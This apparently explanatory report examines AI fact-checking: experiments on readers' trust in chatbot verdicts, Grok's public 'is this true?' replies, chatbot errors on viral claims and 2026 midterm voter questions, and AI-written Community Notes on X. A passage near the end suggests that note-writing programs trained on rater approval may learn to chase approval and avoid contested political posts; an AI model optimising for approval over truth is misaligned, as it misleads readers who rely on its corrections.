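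The table shows the results of both formulas for 100 claims. The "even" checker is wrong about 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The "suspicious" checker is also wrong about 10% of false claims, but it labels half of the true ones false.

| Checker | What readers see | 90 false, 10 true | 50 false, 50 true | 10 false, 90 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Every verdict | +67 | +70 | +73 |
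| Even | Warnings only | +62 | +30 | −2 |
| Suspicious | Every verdict | +59 | +32 | +5 |
| Suspicious | Warnings only | +58 | +11 | −36 |

On the left, where the mix of claims resembles a fact-checker's archive, all four arrangements do well. On the right, where most claims are true, the even checker issues nine correct warnings and nine wrong ones, and the wrong ones do slightly more harm than the correct ones do good. To break even there with warnings alone, it could mislabel no more than about 8% of true claims. If only two claims in 100 were false, the limit would be about 1.5%.

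These totals depend on the assumptions. If believing a falsehood is twice as bad as doubting a truth, the −2 becomes about +5. If readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true, the figures for warnings get worse. The totals also weigh everyone's losses equally, although a politician whose accurate statement gets a "false" label suffers most of the harm from that error.

Doing better than readers who have no help is also an easy standard to meet. In Si and colleagues' results, readers did 8 points better with a correct explanation than with the source paragraphs from Wikipedia, and 19 points worse with a wrong one. The explanation is therefore the better choice only if the model is wrong less than about 30% of the time (8 ÷ (8 + 19)). Systems tested on recent claims from the open web, with four possible labels, were wrong about 40% of the time. At that rate, readers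 would do about three points better with the sources. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and a web search on a new political claim would seldom do as well.

### Who chooses to look

Most of these experiments showed a verdict to people who had agreed to read it. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's assessments optional, about half of the participants looked at nearly all of them (36.7 out of 40 on average), and the rest looked at about seven or eight.

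People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had looked at ChatGPT's assessment of it, even though ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. They were also more willing to share any headline they had checked, true or false. The assessments may not have misled them, because people chose which ones to open. They may have checked headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and ignored the answer when it went against them.

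When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Most people would therefore avoid a politically opposed chatbot if they could, and the finding that people accept corrections from one comes mainly from an experiment that assigned it to them.

An experiment that assigns people to see a verdict can estimate the effect of a label that a platform places under every post, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot that people choose to consult. People who consult a chatbot differ from those who don't, and the claims they ask about differ from other claims because people ask about posts they doubt or want confirmed. The harm done by a given error rate depends on the mix of true and false claims they ask about.

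### What remains after a week, a month or half a year

Jaidka and colleagues tested whether a chatbot teaches people to check claims for themselves. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs, some with false captions. The chatbot asked some of them questions that led them through five steps of checking, while others received a written explanation, only links to sources, or no help. The chatbot improved discernment most, but the effect was tiny (d = 0.10). All three kinds of help slightly reduced willingness to share false items, by about 0.12.

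A week later, without help, none of the groups kept an advantage. The chatbot group had slipped relative to the control group, but the pooled result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09) and the pattern differed between countries. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot left no lasting skill than that it did harm.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, they judged whether news items with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 points during the conversations, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

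The researchers see this as a sign of dependence on the AI. But no comparison group did the same tasks without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any conversation, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The chatbot was also unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong.

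Longer exposure to ordinary fact-checks has had better results. For *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) worked with Africa Check to send South Africans three fact-checks every two weeks for six months over WhatsApp. The sample was 8,947 Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. People who also received small payments for answering quizzes about the fact-checks became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories the messages had not covered. One-sentence summaries with a link worked at least as well as podcasts of several minutes. The fact-checks also made people more favourable to the government and more likely to report following its COVID-19 advice, so sustained corrections can change political attitudes.

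It was hard to interest people without the payments, and the messages did not change which news people consumed or how often they verified it. Professionals wrote all the fact-checks. No trial of comparable length seems to have tested machine verdicts, which would be far cheaper to send but sometimes wrong.

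## Chatbots that answer "is this true?"

On X, a reader can reply to a post, tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, and ask "is this true?" Grok posts a public answer in the thread, usually within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an X account that people can tag in the same way.

A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed a post that used a school survey to compare the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. When a user asked Grok to check the post, Grok endorsed it, with "no agenda, just numbers talking". Perplexity also found it true. Perplexity gave a different answer when another user asked a different question, and a more detailed prompt produced a warning that comparing the two states directly might mislead. The first two replies confirmed the figures but missed what the comparison left out. Programs typically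 fail on half-truths in this way.

### Who asks and who sees the answer

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a later version of the paper puts the number at about 1.56 million. Most requests were about subjects such as politics and the economy. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

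People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. In an experiment in the earlier version of the paper, Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So people seem to choose between machine checkers much as they chose between the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built.

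In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied everything people use Grok for. They sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on X, March to May 2025, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. About 37% were requests for information and 18% were requests to verify something. The rest included debates, jokes and requests for pictures. Renault and colleagues found that only 7.6% of messages to the two bots were fact-checking requests, but they covered a longer period and counted only requests in English.

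About 77% of the users in the sample asked Grok only once, and 1.5% asked five times or more, but this was just after Grok's launch, when many people were probably trying it out. The practice has continued, though. Wack and Warren's 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026 contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 240,000 a month, at least as many as in 2025.

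The answers are public, but few people see them. The median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, because most of these exchanges are deep in a thread. A wrong answer therefore usually misleads one person and a few bystanders, while a correct answer does not reach the thousands who saw only the original post. A few replies do get many views, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure what happens when someone shares a screenshot.

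People ask chatbots to check posts late, which reduces the advantage of a one-minute reply. In the 2025 sample, the median request for verification came six hours after the post. That was still about 15 hours before the median correction from Community Notes, which X shows under a post once enough contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Someone had already asked Grok about 86% of the posts that eventually got a note. For most of a post's active life, then, a chatbot's answer is the only check available on X, and only people who ask for it or find it see it.

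### How Grok compares with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. In the later version of their paper, Grok-3, the model behind Grok for much of 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

It would be a mistake to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy, because the people it is measured against also make mistakes. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that each post has one correct rating, that each checker makes mistakes independently, and that mistakes fall equally on the two wrong ratings. If a checker is right with probability *p*, two checkers agree with probability

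*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2

Under these assumptions, 59.3% agreement means that each checker is right about 75% of the time, and a chatbot that agrees with such a checker 57.9% of the time would be right about 73% of the time. The assumptions are crude, and nobody knows the correct ratings, but the calculation shows that two fairly good checkers can disagree on four posts in ten.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that, on these posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would.

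- **The size of the gap.** With 188 posts, chance alone could move the figure for Grok by about seven points in either direction. In the earlier version of the paper the figures were 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, a gap that the researchers did call significant.
- **The kind of mistake.** An agreement rate treats all disagreements alike. Two professionals may differ mostly over whether a post is false or uncertain, while a chatbot may call a false post true. The second mistake is much worse for the reader.
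- **The standard.** A fact-checker rating a post alone is not the same as a published fact-check, which editors review as well.
- **The posts.** Both Grok and Perplexity had answered questions about all 188, so they may not resemble the posts that only one person asked about.

The replies also give readers little to check, so those who doubt a verdict often have to search for evidence themselves. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

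### People also doubt true posts

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often the posts that people question are true. They removed posts that had since disappeared and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294. Grok answered at least once on 24,439 of these. It judged 40.0% of them true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Of the posts it judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true.

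People who ask for a check are therefore about as likely to be asking about an accurate post as an inaccurate one. Most systems for correcting misinformation deal only with inaccurate posts. Wack and Warren matched the posts with Community Notes data from October 2026, seven months later, so every post had plenty of time to receive a note.

| | Grok's verdict "true" | Grok's verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|
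| Posts | 9,785 | 9,257 |
| Contributors wrote at least one note | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| X displayed a note calling the post misleading | 1.6% | 7.0% |

X displayed a note on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts. Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the sampled posts. X's rules barred all of them from being shown, although other contributors rated them helpful more often than the critical notes (61% of ratings versus 50%).

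Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. In a collection of checks from 39 organisations, about 8% of verdicts were "true", probably because journalists choose to check statements they suspect are false. Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation that answers readers' questions, is the exception at 74%.

If about half of the questioned posts are accurate, a service that confirms true posts and refutes false ones can do much more good than one that only issues warnings, as the estimate based on He and colleagues' results suggested.

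But "accurate" in this research means that Grok answered "true". Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge 600 of the exchanges independently. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. After adjusting for its judgments, the share of true posts was still near half. This agreement is some evidence that Grok's verdicts were right, but not proof, because Pavlíček and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

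Not every question expresses doubt, either. A language model classified about a quarter of the queries as rhetorical or not real questions, such as jibes at the post's author. Excluding these raised the share of "true" verdicts slightly, to 53.2%. Some of the remaining users may have already believed the post and wanted the chatbot to back them up in an argument.

A political post can also mislead even when its central claim is true. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. In 98 of them, the note writers called the central claim false, so readers could find opposite verdicts on the same platform, and Wack and Warren did not establish which was right. In another 64, the writers did not dispute the facts but objected to the framing, missing context, a detail or the date. On such a post, Grok's "true" and the critical note can both be correct. George Osborne's claim about household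 income would fit this description, and a reader told only that it was true would not learn how it misleads.

### Asking chatbots about false claims

Most people who check something with a chatbot do it in private, with ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar product. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing how chatbots answer such questions in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. They asked again after the article appeared.

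In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Twenty-seven of those 33 concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window as real, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. The errors about text were fewer but more political. For example, Grok wrongly denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

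The chatbots' answers often improved after Full Fact published a fact-check. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, and several answers cited Full Fact. Other errors remained. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

The 39 errors do not give an error rate because Full Fact did not publish the number of questions. Google pointed out that the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its service for developers instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to posts instead of the pictures. These objections have some merit, since a model that receives only a link may never see the picture. But ordinary users paste links too, and a careful checker would say when it couldn't open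 one.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more favourable result. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false stories online, chose 15 that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it started correctly, assessed the premise accurately and reached the right conclusion.

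NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. This is the comparison that matters for most readers, since few would otherwise have gone to a professional. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, even though a search engine passed if just one relevant result did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

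The two tests differ mainly in timing. Full Fact questioned the chatbots before its own article existed, often about pictures from that week's news, while many of the propaganda stories were months old, so others had had time to rebut them. Chatbots are weakest in the first hours of a story, when people most want an answer. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, users who asked chatbots to verify posts got more falsehoods, according to eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*.

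A single test can also be misleading if a chatbot's answers change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of them, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The most common faults were presenting old information as current and applying rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. In a few cases the answer changed materially over time or with the wording of the question, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

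A chatbot's answer about a claim can change from one day to the next, and the chatbot does not notify people who got the earlier answer, whereas a newspaper that changes a verdict publishes a correction.

### Voters' questions before the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted the largest set of tests so far. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an October Pew survey in which only 8% of voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. But about 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), so many more will have seen AI answers without looking for them.

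The most detailed study is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. They asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Another study, for the non-profit IFPG, tested seven chatbots in October, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on it. The Washington Post examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The reported error rates range from zero to more than half.

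| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Sept–Oct 2025 | A factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | Jan–Feb 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG, how to vote | Oct 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
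| Washington Post | Oct 2026 | No congressional district for an address, or the wrong one | about 59% |

Much of the variation in error rates comes from how errors are defined. The Washington Post's figure combines two failures that Wilkins reports separately. The chatbots found no district for 48% of addresses, and 22% of the districts they did find were wrong. They therefore gave a wrong district for about 11% of addresses and more often gave none, which is less dangerous. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. IFPG's rate for all its voter questions was only 5.1%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026).

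The fall to 0% in States United's study is real progress but smaller than it looks. The second round covered three states instead of six. Partway through it, Google also replaced its written summaries of election questions with bare lists of links, which can hardly contain a factual error and made up at least a fifth of the answers in that round. Answers without errors could also leave out information voters needed. ChatGPT omitted candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of all its answers.

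The studies agreed more on which models did better than on how often they were right. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, 66% of Grok 4.3's and 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In IFPG's study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their error rates are probably higher than a national average.

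A quarter of their questions came close to political fact-checking. Each pushed a false or misleading claim about elections in a particular state, on subjects such as voting by non-citizens or tampering with voting machines. All six models refuted most of these claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them. Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark gave evasive answers more often than the others, 18% and 22% of the time.

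The same models that resisted well-known falsehoods about elections gave a faulty answer to more than a quarter of ordinary questions about how to vote. One likely reason is that officials and journalists have rebutted the claims about voting machines many times, so a search easily finds the rebuttals, while a registration deadline may appear correctly on one county's website and wrongly on a dozen pages left over from 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers.

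The share of accurate and complete answers also varied by language, from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out conditions and exceptions. The models refuted false claims about equally well in both languages. Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

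Citations let readers check a chatbot's answer, but they are not a dependable sign that the answer is good. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the sources a model cited and its accuracy. When the company Forum AI studied four chatbots' answers about the news, the most polished answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

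## Machine-written notes that users vote on

A Community Note appears directly under the post, where every reader can see it, while a chatbot's reply can be deep in a thread. Twitter, now X, started the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate each one "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Since September 2025, programs have been able to write notes too. Raters can see that a program wrote the note, and it has to pass the same vote as any other.

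### How ratings become a score

If a simple majority decided, the side with more raters could promote its own notes and bury the others. X instead uses a model that predicts every rating. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- **μ** is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is how generous this particular rater is.
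- **f_u** and **f_n** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- **i_n** is the support that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A computer finds the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the viewpoint terms is only a fifth of the penalty on the others, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting scale closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive on the right.

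Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the current rules. X shows a note if its score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, provided it meets some further conditions. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, as if each note began with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing:

score = average support × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and the average support is the mean rating after subtracting each rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint.

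In an invented example, two people write notes under a post repeating Trump's claim about 700,000 manufacturing jobs. Every rater has a starting point (μ + i_u) of 0.3, so a "helpful" rating adds 0.7 and a "not helpful" rating subtracts 0.3. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

| | Note A, early | Note A, later | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
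| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.08 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Note's score | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Shown? | No | Yes | No |

Later, Note A's average support is (18 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3) ÷ 20 = 0.6, and its score is 0.6 × 20 ÷ 28.97 = 0.41. After ten ratings its approval was the same, but it did not yet have enough ratings. Four out of five raters liked Note B, but viewpoint accounts for most of this in the model, leaving an average support of only 0.2.

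Laprevotte points out that, under this formula, a "helpful" rating from a very generous rater can lower a note's score. If five centrists with a starting point of 0.7 also found Note A helpful, each would add only 0.3, and the score would fall just below 0.40. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, but only after the main model has evaluated them.

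### How X's own program writes notes

The largest machine writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses the same public interface as outside developers' programs. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe how it works and how it performed in June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

A new program must first write 50 test notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinion. Its daily limit then depends on its record. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it showed, then divides by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

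X gives the programs posts in four feeds of different sizes. A post gets into a feed when users request a note on it or signal doubt in other ways, for example by asking Grok whether it is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,000 a day and is open only to programs with a good record.

The Community Writer then works in five steps:

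1. **Select.** A model predicts whether a post will end up with a shown note, based on its content, how it is spreading and the author's history. It drops posts that too few people will see, because a note needs about ten ratings to succeed.
2. **Draft.** Two versions of Grok research the post on the web and on X. One of them has had extra training on what people found helpful in past notes. Each can write up to three drafts, or decline if the post is not misleading or the sources are too thin.
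3. **Reject.** One model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If the post has a picture or video, a third looks at screenshots of the cited pages to see whether they support what the note says about it.
4. **Revise.** If X has not shown the note after one hour, and again after three, the program may propose a substantially different one.
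5. **Delete.** The program checks the ratings every minute. From the third rating onwards, it can withdraw a note that a model expects to fail, which saves volunteers the trouble of rating it.

Most posts drop out along the way. The table follows those from the largest feed over the four weeks from 2 to 29 June.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the selection model | 116,649 |
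| Received a draft | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a shown note | 946 |

The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human-written note in those weeks, but only 55.8% remained after the selection model filtered the feed.

Over the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all shown notes while receiving 22% of contributors' ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as everyone else. Deletion must account for part of this, since a note deleted after four ratings receives no more.

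Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no proposed note from a person and 30% had none from a program. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that machine notes add to human ones. But people might have written notes for some of those 42% if a program hadn't, because a volunteer who sees a decent note already proposed has little reason to write another. Better evidence is that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

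These shares leave out notes from a pilot called Collaborative Notes, so the real share of machine-written notes is somewhat larger. In the pilot, a volunteer with a good record flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and the model can rewrite it in response to ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Why three evaluations disagree

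Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program that writes notes and ran it on X for three months. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. The program wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for 6.9% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

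*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) instead analysed every note on the platform over seven months. The study was written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. The figures in the last column below are calculated from the counts and shares that Miller and colleagues report.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
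| Period | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Sept 2025–March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Machine notes | 1,614 from one program | 31,464 from 24 accounts | about 40,000 from X's program |
| Compared with | Human notes on the same posts | All human notes | All other notes, human and machine |
| Machine notes shown | 13.1% | 18.0% | about 9% |
| Other notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% | about 6% |

Machine-written notes did worse than human-written ones in the first study, twice as well in the second, and about one and a half times as well in the third. Three differences between the studies explain most of the variation in results.

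Machine-written notes tend to arrive later than human ones because X gives a program a post only after enough users have flagged it, whereas a person can write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's data came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and machine notes 22. Under the scoring formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average support of 0.56 to reach a score of 0.40, while a note with 51 needs only 0.47. The delay affects the Community Writer less because it has access to the largest feed, where the median post is three hours old on arrival, compared with ten hours in the smallest.

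Most notes never reach a verdict, and all of these count as failures in the share of notes shown. Purnell therefore also looked only at notes that did reach a verdict. Raters approved 88.8% of those written by machines and 68.5% of those written by people. But this measure leaves out the notes that matter most for political claims, which are those X's filter blocked because their support came from one side of the political spectrum. Of the 22,499 machine notes still waiting for a verdict, Purnell counted 7,040 that lacked ratings, so the filter must have blocked about 15,500.

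**Choice of posts.** Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that users had flagged and a program had judged worth correcting, so a high success rate is to be expected. Purnell's human notes covered everything, including a great deal of cryptocurrency spam. About 18% of them also argued that a post was *not* misleading, and X never shows such notes. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.9%. The Community Writer took on posts from the larger feeds that other programs mostly avoid. Its rate is also lower because X counted the results on 30 June, when some of the notes were only a day old.

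The fairest test of the writing itself uses only ratings from people who rated every note on a post. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores from those ratings and got an average of 0.21 for machine notes and 0.18 for human ones, a real but small advantage. When one person had rated both a machine note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The machine note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

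The advantage also depended on the raters' politics. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored machine notes about ten points higher out of 100 than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. X shows a note only when both sides support it, so extra approval from one side does little to get a note shown.

Machine-written notes can do better in tests off the platform. Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, tested a program that identified what was missing from a political post and any existing notes, then searched for it. In 69% of comparisons, evaluators preferred its notes to human-written notes that X had shown. Unlike raters on X, the evaluators were not choosing what to rate in the middle of an argument, and the notes did not have to win over both sides.

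Both field studies found that programs write notes on posts that do not need them. This was the most common complaint about machine notes in Purnell's data, where raters gave it as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, against 42.4% for human notes. One program correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed the joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, which had nothing to do with the post's argument. The programs in Amatya and colleagues' tests also struggled to judge which statements deserve a check, but with user-rated notes, volunteers lose time to such mistakes. Purnell estimates the total at about 6,900 hours over seven months.

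### A bot for the midterms

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours through several campaigns, built a bot that writes notes for the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the bot monitors requests for notes about American elections, finds evidence and drafts a correction, with several models checking one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes out. The bot has addressed rumours such as the false story that the candidate James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution.

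The first difficulty was finding the facts. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors, and so do the social media sites where election officials often post explanations. The bot usually can't read a county clerk's reply on Facebook until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. The checking agent DEFAME had the same problem, but it matters more here because the official is often the only person who knows what happened, and on election day officials are too busy to update their websites for every rumour.

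DiResta separates two kinds of election falsehood. Claims about when polls close or which identification voters need are easy to check against an official page, if the bot can open it. Rumours about a suspicious video or a spreadsheet that doesn't add up are harder to check, because someone has to find out what the video shows, and some turn out to be true.

The second difficulty was getting users to agree on which notes to show. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The claim began with a screenshot of the Associated Press results page taken while the page was updating, and X's owner, Elon Musk, was among those who spread it. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations, and fact-checkers quickly wrote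 about them. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), DiResta counts about fifty notes that tried to correct the rumour. X showed none of them because raters could not agree.

A better writer would not have changed that outcome, because the facts were simple, the sources were good, and both people and programs had written notes.

### What "helpful" measures

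All three evaluations measured raters' approval, and none had fact-checkers judge whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker came closest to checking accuracy by looking at sources, and found that machine notes cited somewhat more reliable ones. That is encouraging, but a note can still misstate what a reliable source such as Reuters reported.

Approval is some evidence that a note is true. A false note would have to convince people on both sides, which is hard when one side has a reason to look for the error. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But medicine has authorities that most raters accept, and there is no equally good estimate for political notes.

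The vote is much worse at finding true notes than at keeping out false ones, because Wojcik and colleagues designed it to put precision ahead of recall. Singh and colleagues show the result in politics, where raters found 3.57% of the notes on 78,698 American posts up to September 2025 helpful and 4.19% unhelpful. They reached no verdict on the other 92% or so.

A "not helpful" rating is also poor evidence that a note is wrong. In Purnell's data, raters ticked "incorrect" in only about 32% of their "not helpful" ratings, for machine and human notes alike. They also objected to missing points, speculation, biased language or there being a note at all. Singh and colleagues mention accurate notes that fail because they address the wrong claim or leave out context that raters expected.

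The results also depend on whose ratings count. In the original version, X ran the model once, then dropped raters whose judgments had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed roughly half of the raters. It excluded careless and malicious raters, but it also selected the remaining ones partly for agreeing with the outcome. The parties still differed over the chosen notes, which nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found helpful in a 2022 survey of Twitter users.

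The difference between approval and truth matters more when machines write the notes, because they learn from approval. The Community Writer's selection model, its specially trained version of Grok, its main rejector and its deletion model all learned from which notes raters had liked. Miller and colleagues describe the notes as following "community taste and demand". If raters reward a calm tone and two links to news agencies, the program will learn to supply them. Because a failed note reduces its quota, it will also learn to avoid posts on which the two sides will never agree, and those include a good share of political misinformation.

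Notes should work well against half-truths, since they can add a missing fact without accusing anyone of lying. Machine writers marked 80.3% of the posts they corrected as missing important context, compared with 59.5% for human writers. For George Osborne's claim about household income, a note could give the four-quarter comparison. But raters would have to agree that the omission matters, and Osborne's supporters might reasonably argue that the post was accurate and needed no note.

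### Fewer shares, but late

Once X shows a note, people share the post less. Wojcik and colleagues tested this by showing notes to a random subset of users during normal use of Twitter. Those who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Studies that track a post's total spread have found larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite one that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. The second also found that the odds of an author deleting the post roughly doubled. The larger effects are plausible because when someone decides not to repost, their followers are also less likely to see the post.

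Notes can change beliefs too. In the 2022 survey, people who saw a misleading post with a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

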